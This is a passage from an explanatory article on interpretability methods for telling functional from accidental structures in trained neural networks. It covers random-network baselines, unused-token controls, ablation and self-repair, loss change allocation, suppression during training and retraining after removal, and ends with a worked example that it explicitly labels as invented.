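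The average score is therefore a poor measure of what training has built. The features behind it could change completely even if it stayed level across checkpoints. However, Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random models by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words. Features became less dependent on single words in later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

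The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues used Pythia's untrained checkpoints, as well as models with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the matched models were closer to the trained model. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A difference between the first and last checkpoints could therefore come partly from the size of the weights, and comparing the trained model with a matched random model helps to check for that.

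Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar test to the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and ran it on trained language models. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether editing features changed the model's behaviour as intended, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Some apparent discoveries about the network may therefore come from the autoencoder's flexibility.

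If a pattern is just as strong in the untrained checkpoint, its presence later is not evidence that training created it. The network may still use it, as the courier model used a rush-hour weight that was right from the start. If the pattern appears only after training starts, and random weights scaled to the same size don't show it, then training probably produced it. It may still have no function, since training with Adam also produces a useless alignment of features with individual positions.

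## Which experiments can settle the question?

A trend is evidence of function only if functional and accidental patterns tend to follow different trends. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Suppose half the patterns at an early checkpoint are functional, and that 90% of the functional ones and 60% of the accidental ones survive to a later checkpoint. The probability that a surviving pattern is functional is then

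(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If a pattern is equally likely to be functional or accidental, and 90% of functional patterns and 60% of accidental ones survive, then seeing it survive raises the probability that it is functional from 50% to only 60%. If just 10% of accidental patterns survived, the probability would rise to 90%. These percentages are illustrative. Researchers rarely know how often accidental patterns survive, and the main purpose of a control is to measure that rate.

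The same rule applies to shrinkage. In the first case, training shrinks 10% of functional patterns and 40% of accidental ones, so a pattern that shrinks has an 80% chance of being accidental. But if training shrank half of the functional patterns, that chance would fall to 44%, and shrinkage would be slight evidence that a pattern is functional.

The starting odds have to describe patterns at the earlier checkpoint. Researchers often find a pattern in the finished network and then look back, which guarantees that it survived. If their odds describe patterns in finished networks, they can't count survival as evidence a second time. Adding checkpoints doesn't help much, because one slow decay could explain ten similar measurements.

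The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Compare it with something useless

A structure known to be useless shows how much of a pattern would survive the same training run without a function. Many language models contain such structures by accident. A model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and some tokens in its vocabulary never occur in the training text. If the model has separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them, an unused token's input embedding has a gradient of exactly zero, so only weight decay can change it.

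Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find tokens that models had barely seen in training. In OLMo v1.7, an open language model, the input embeddings of unused tokens had shrunk almost to zero. In the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay, they had not. They had not in Pythia either, because its training code applied decay only to weights that took part in processing the current batch. In Pythia, then, the survival of an input embedding says nothing about whether the model uses it. (The middle layers process every token, so this exemption doesn't protect them.)

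Good candidates for controls include placeholder tokens and the 13 byte values that never occur in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. Where they can, researchers should check that these tokens are absent from the training data. Land and Bartolo found that some tokens they expected to be unused, such as the marker for a masked word, had apparently occurred in training, probably in code and guides about language models.

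The output embedding table is a poor control because even the embeddings of tokens that never occur have a function. The model scores every token at every position, so training keeps pushing down the scores of those tokens, which lowers the loss. Models that use one table for both input and output embeddings, such as GPT-2, therefore have no clean control of this kind.

Suppose unused embeddings keep 74% of their size between two checkpoints. If a pattern also keeps 74%, its survival is no evidence of function. If it keeps 95%, something is offsetting the decay, but the cause could be noise or weights the pattern shares with something useful. Unused embeddings receive no noise, so comparing against them can make a useless pattern elsewhere in the model look functional.

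A closer match would be to give a common word two interchangeable input tokens and pick one at random each time the word appears. The difference between the two tokens' embeddings can't help the model predict anything, but it receives noisy gradients like most other weights. Researchers would have to set this up before training.

### Remove it at every checkpoint

Plotting a pattern's size and the effect of ablating it over training shows whether the two change together. If the pattern shrinks while the effect grows, it is not becoming less important. It may be vestigial if it persists after the effect has disappeared.

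The effect of a removal needs a baseline, because removing anything may do some damage. Ranadive and colleagues removed random units at the same epochs as class-selective ones. The damage from random removals stayed roughly the same over training, so the change they saw for selective units didn't come from the network becoming more robust to removals in general. Stecher and colleagues used control groups matched on other properties when they removed persistent features. The direction of the effect also matters, since Turner and colleagues' helpfulness scores showed that removing a weight can improve predictions.

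Removing parts one at a time can hide what they do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character by finding a matching one in its prompt. The second layer developed several induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier match and copy what came after it. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. But the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy with all the others in its layer switched off. It is therefore useful to test a part with the others removed, in addition to removing parts one at a time.

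Some parts also change what they do after another part is ablated, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual heads on ordinary text, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

Ablating one part at a time can make a functional part look useless. Suppose part A outputs 1, part B outputs ReLU(1 − A), part C always outputs 0, and the network adds the three together. The total is 1. Removing A leaves it at 1 because B then outputs 1 instead of 0, and removing only B or only C also changes nothing. Removing A and B together lowers the total to 0, which shows that B, unlike C, can affect the output.

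Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a test. They score each candidate part by

growth = (effect of removing it after the main parts have gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact network)

In the example, B scores 1 and C scores 0. One test of the method used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with "Mary" and "John". Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary". Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ranking heads by growth placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact network.

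Their control is a good example for other studies. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that matched the real group in depth, damage to the task and how much they disturbed the output. Removing the matched groups didn't expose the backups, which then ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. So the result depended on which heads they removed, not just on how badly the removal damaged the model.

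*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from parts that were already active before the ablation. The researchers studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the measured effect. Many later neurons and other directions opposed those main neurons in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the researchers weakened the main signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On this view, ablation reduces existing opposition rather than activating an unused backup. This helps explain why training would keep such parts, since a part that is active in the intact model can affect the loss. Even a part that opposes the right answer may lower the loss if it stops the model from being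 overconfident.

The same paper points out that standard ablations vary in strength. To compare them, it defines a dose:

dose = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Here a is the neuron's activation on a statement, a′ is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the value the researcher substitutes. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes its signal, and −1 reverses it. If the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal. Substituting a dataset average of 5 gives a dose of 0.5 on the true statement, which removes half of the signal.

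The choice of replacement value matters for plots across checkpoints. Suppose both activations later rose by 4, from 6 and 2 to 10 and 6. The signal would stay the same size, but setting the neuron to zero would now give a dose of −4. The ablation would move the higher activation by 10 instead of 6, so the measured effect could grow by two-thirds although the neuron's role hadn't changed. Substituting each checkpoint's own midpoint avoids this.

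Being replaceable is different from being useless. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured how well one attention head can stand in for another. They delete head i, rescale head j to compensate as well as possible, and calculate

substitutability = 1 − (damage left after rescaling j) / (damage from deleting i)

In an image model, choosing the best substitute head and scale separately for each image recovered 37% of the damage on average, compared with 0.15% for one fixed substitute without rescaling. The best substitute also varied from image to image. A head may therefore serve a function that other heads could partly take over, but only with adjustments that the network doesn't make on its own.

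*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* also tracked these relations over 100 epochs of training. In the first epoch, deleting a head changed the output so little that the ratio of ablation effects was unreliable, so a low score at that point didn't mean that the heads had independent functions. The same caution applies to any ratio of ablation effects.

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suppose part A adds 3 to the output and part B subtracts 3. Neither is useful, but removing A alone makes every answer wrong by 3. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but in a real network, researchers may not know which parts to remove together. In their study of grammar in BERT, Chen and colleagues raised the similar possibility that a network might not easily do without a vestigial structure because it is entangled with parts that produce and cancel information.

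### Follow the credit during training

An ablation asks what a structure does now. Loss change allocation, introduced by Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, asks which weights lowered the loss by moving. For a small step, the share of weight i is

A_i = g_i × Δw_i

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on the whole training set and Δw_i is the change in the weight. A negative value means that the movement helped. The shares add up to approximately the total change in loss.

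In the courier model without decay, the rain weight rises from 0 to 10 and receives all the credit, a change of −50 in the loss. The rush-hour weight receives none because it never moves, although removing it would raise the loss by 12.5. The method therefore tests function in the historical sense, meaning whether training changed the weight in a way that lowered the loss. It can't show that a weight with no credit is useless now.

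The basic version misses the case that matters most for the persistence inference. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the rush-hour weight stays at 4.95 because the loss and the decay push it equally hard in opposite directions, so its share is zero. Splitting each step into a gradient part and a decay part solves this. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient part lowers the loss by about 0.000245 per step, and the decay part raises it by the same amount. That pair of numbers is direct evidence that the loss is holding the weight in place. For a pattern spread over many weights, the same calculation works along the pattern's direction.

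The simple formula is inaccurate for large steps. If the rain weight jumped from 0 to 10 in one step, the gradient at the start would be −10 and the formula would give −100, twice the true change. Lan and colleagues therefore average the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Here those gradients are −10, −5 and 0, so the weighted average is −5, and multiplying it by the step of 10 gives the correct −50. In their networks, the simple formula overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% to 4,250%.

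Credit was very noisy. Across several small image classifiers, only 50–58% of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss on an average step. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the first and last layers raised the loss overall in ten runs, while every other layer lowered it.

The network may still need those layers. When Lan and colleagues froze the first layer at its random starting values, it no longer raised the loss, but the other layers lowered the loss less and the final loss was no better. Freezing the last layer did improve the final loss. The network still passed its activations through both layers, so the harm came from how their weights changed during training. Making the last layer respond faster to new gradients also reduced nearby layers' credit for lowering the loss, so a layer's credit depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

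These experiments used no weight decay and only small networks, partly because the method needs gradients on the whole training set. In networks trained with weight decay, a steady push from the loss that offsets the decay would still be good evidence that a pattern is functional. If the loss exerted no push on average, that would count against function, provided the researcher had enough data to tell a weak push from noise.

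### Change the training recipe

Another way to separate explanations is to train again with a different decay coefficient, optimizer, length or random seed. The explanations predict different results.

| Why the pattern persists | Double the weight decay | Train much longer | Change the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss maintains it | Usually shrinks a little | Stays | Usually returns, perhaps in other neurons |
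| It is a fading leftover | Fades twice as fast | Disappears | A different leftover appears |
| It is noise under AdamW | Settles about 29% lower | Stays at that level | Similar size, different details |
| It is a by-product of something useful | Follows the useful structure | Stays | May or may not return |

The last row is the main source of error. With three features in two dimensions, some interference appears with every seed, even though the interference only does harm. Changing the optimizer exposes by-products of the optimizer itself, such as the alignment with individual positions that Adam causes, but it may also lead the network to a different solution.

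A pattern that varies between seeds may still be useful, because networks can solve the same task in different ways and the pattern may be essential in the runs that have it. Strong weight decay can destroy useful structure, as it did in Doshi's addition networks, so small changes in weight decay are easier to interpret than large ones.

Changing the training recipe can also directly test the inference drawn from shrinkage. Sager and colleagues equalised the learning signals of neurons that normally shrink during training, which kept those neurons in use.

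### Suppress it or supply it during learning

If a network can't learn an ability without a structure, the structure mattered for learning it, whatever an ablation of the finished network shows. Chen and colleagues tested this in BERT by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + c × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive c suppresses the attention pattern and a negative c promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

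| Training | Loss | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the grammar test, the model chooses between an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, so guessing would score 0.50. Judged by the average score, suppression removed only part of the ability, though it prevented the sudden improvement seen in ordinary models. Chen and colleagues note that the suppressed models eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar.

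The second row shows why a rise in the loss isn't enough. Promoting the pattern raised the loss even more than suppressing it did, so a strong extra term can do damage in either direction. The drop in the grammar score is better evidence because it occurred only with suppression. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated attention pattern would be a useful control. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could affect something closely associated with the pattern.

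The result of a suppression experiment also depends on when the suppression ends. The suppressed models had their own early improvement at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that they were learning a different strategy. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during that improvement. After longer suppression, the grammatical attention pattern never made its usual sharp rise. A single suppression experiment can therefore give a misleading answer.

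The opposite experiment is to supply a structure from the start. Singh and colleagues did this by clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Without clamping, the loss in their task stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. Making one first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous item barely changed this pattern. Supplying everything the first layer had to do shortened the drop from about 200,000 steps to about 75,000. When they supplied all the steps needed to find the match, so that the network had only to learn copying, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They concluded that the sudden drop came from three parts developing together.

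A version of their toy model with single numbers explains the plateau. Suppose the output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss pushes a upward with a strength of

b × c × (1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, the push on a is only about 0.01. If b and c have already reached 1 while a is still 0.1, the push is 0.9. So a part can receive almost no learning signal early on because the parts it works with haven't formed yet. Loss change allocation would give it little credit at that stage, even though the finished network depends on it.

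Singh and colleagues also trained networks in which only one second-layer head was active. Each of the eight heads could learn the task almost perfectly on its own, so no particular head was necessary, but learning was slower than with all eight. A structure may therefore have been functional in the ordinary run even if suppressing it has no lasting effect. The network may have used it simply because it was available.

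### Remove it and resume training

The last test removes a structure from a trained network, continues training on the same data and checks whether the structure comes back. This comes close to testing the persistence inference directly, by checking whether the loss maintains the structure. In the courier model with decay, the rush-hour weight returns to 4.95 after being set to zero, while the red-label weight stays at zero.

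Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran this kind of experiment on small language models trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models. The table gives F1 scores on the whole task.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
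|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The ability came back quickly but in different neurons, so a researcher tracking only the original ones would have missed its return. In DistilBERT, the largest share of strongly responding neurons shifted from the last layer to an earlier one. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" as well.

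The random control makes these results harder to interpret. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons, and the model recovered from that too. Recovery therefore shows that the models could relearn a task that the training data still rewarded, not that the removed neurons had a special role. Removing half of all the neurons was also very imprecise. A more informative experiment would remove only the structure in question and compare the model with an untouched copy that continues training on the same batches.

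If a structure returns after being disrupted, training tends to produce it, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, because by-products return too. For example, training would restore the two-to-one ratio between the rain and rush-hour weights if someone disturbed it, though the model never uses the ratio. The result is also ambiguous if the structure doesn't return. If the loss recovers anyway, the network has found another way to do the job. If the loss stays higher, the structure may have been useful but hard to rebuild, like the attention pattern in BERT after long suppression.

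### A worked example

Suppose a team has an account of how a language model with 100 million parameters keeps track of open brackets in code. The account explains most of the relevant activity in one layer. The unexplained part, the residual, is 60% as large at step 60,000 as at step 20,000, and the team wants to know whether it is functional. Training uses AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The results below are invented, and the experiments are ordered more by the resources they need than by the strength of their evidence.

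1. **Check the measurement.** The team measures the residual again after normalization and on fresh code, and compares it with the same measurement in a random network with weights of the same size. If the random network had an equally strong residual, or if the trend vanished, the team would stop and fix the measurement. The residual is much weaker in the random network, and the trend holds, so the team continues.

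2. **Compare it with useless structures.** Unused input embeddings keep 30%, as the decay formula predicts. The team had also created 50 pairs of interchangeable tokens before training, and in 15 pairs the useless difference kept at least 60% of its size. If 90% of functional structures do as well, even odds become 75% in favour of function. A residual that had kept only 30% would have gained no support from its survival. At 75%, the team needs a stronger test.

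3. **Remove it at both checkpoints.** Replacing the residual with its average raises the loss on code by 0.004 nats at step 20,000 and by 0.010 at step 60,000. Removing random directions of the same size raises it by 0.001 each time. If the residual had done no more damage than the random directions, the team would have repeated the test with the main bracket-tracking parts removed, to look for a backup, and then on rare kinds of code. If those tests had also found nothing, it would have reported no detectable function. As it is, the effect has grown while the size has fallen, so the team rejects the idea that the residual is fading into irrelevance. The damage could still come from parts that have merely adapted to its presence.

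4. **Resume training without it.** The team removes the residual at step 60,000 and trains for another 10,000 steps beside an untouched copy. The residual returns to 85% of its former size, and the gap in loss closes as it does. During the recovery, the loss gradient pushes the residual up more strongly than decay pulls it down. If the loss had recovered without the residual, the team would have called it dispensable and stopped. Because it came back, the team has to check whether it is a by-product.

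5. **Suppress it from the start.** In three new runs, the team penalises the residual throughout training. The loss on code ends 0.012 nats higher than in ordinary runs, compared with 0.003 for equally strong penalties on random directions. No difference from the random penalties would have meant that the model could learn the task just as well in another way. With this result, the team concludes that the residual is functional for code in this model, while allowing that the penalty may also have hit something closely tied to it.

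6. **Test the part that training removed.** The evidence so far concerns the 60% that survived. Starting again from step 20,000, the team trains a copy that holds the residual at its original size. The loss at step 60,000 is the same as in the ordinary run, so the finished model doesn't need the lost 40%. Before calling that part accidental, the team goes back to step 20,000 and scales the residual down to 60% without any further training. If the loss on code doesn't change, "accidental" is a reasonable description. In this case it rises by 0.002 nats, so the team records that the lost part was useful at step 20,000 and that the model later managed without it.
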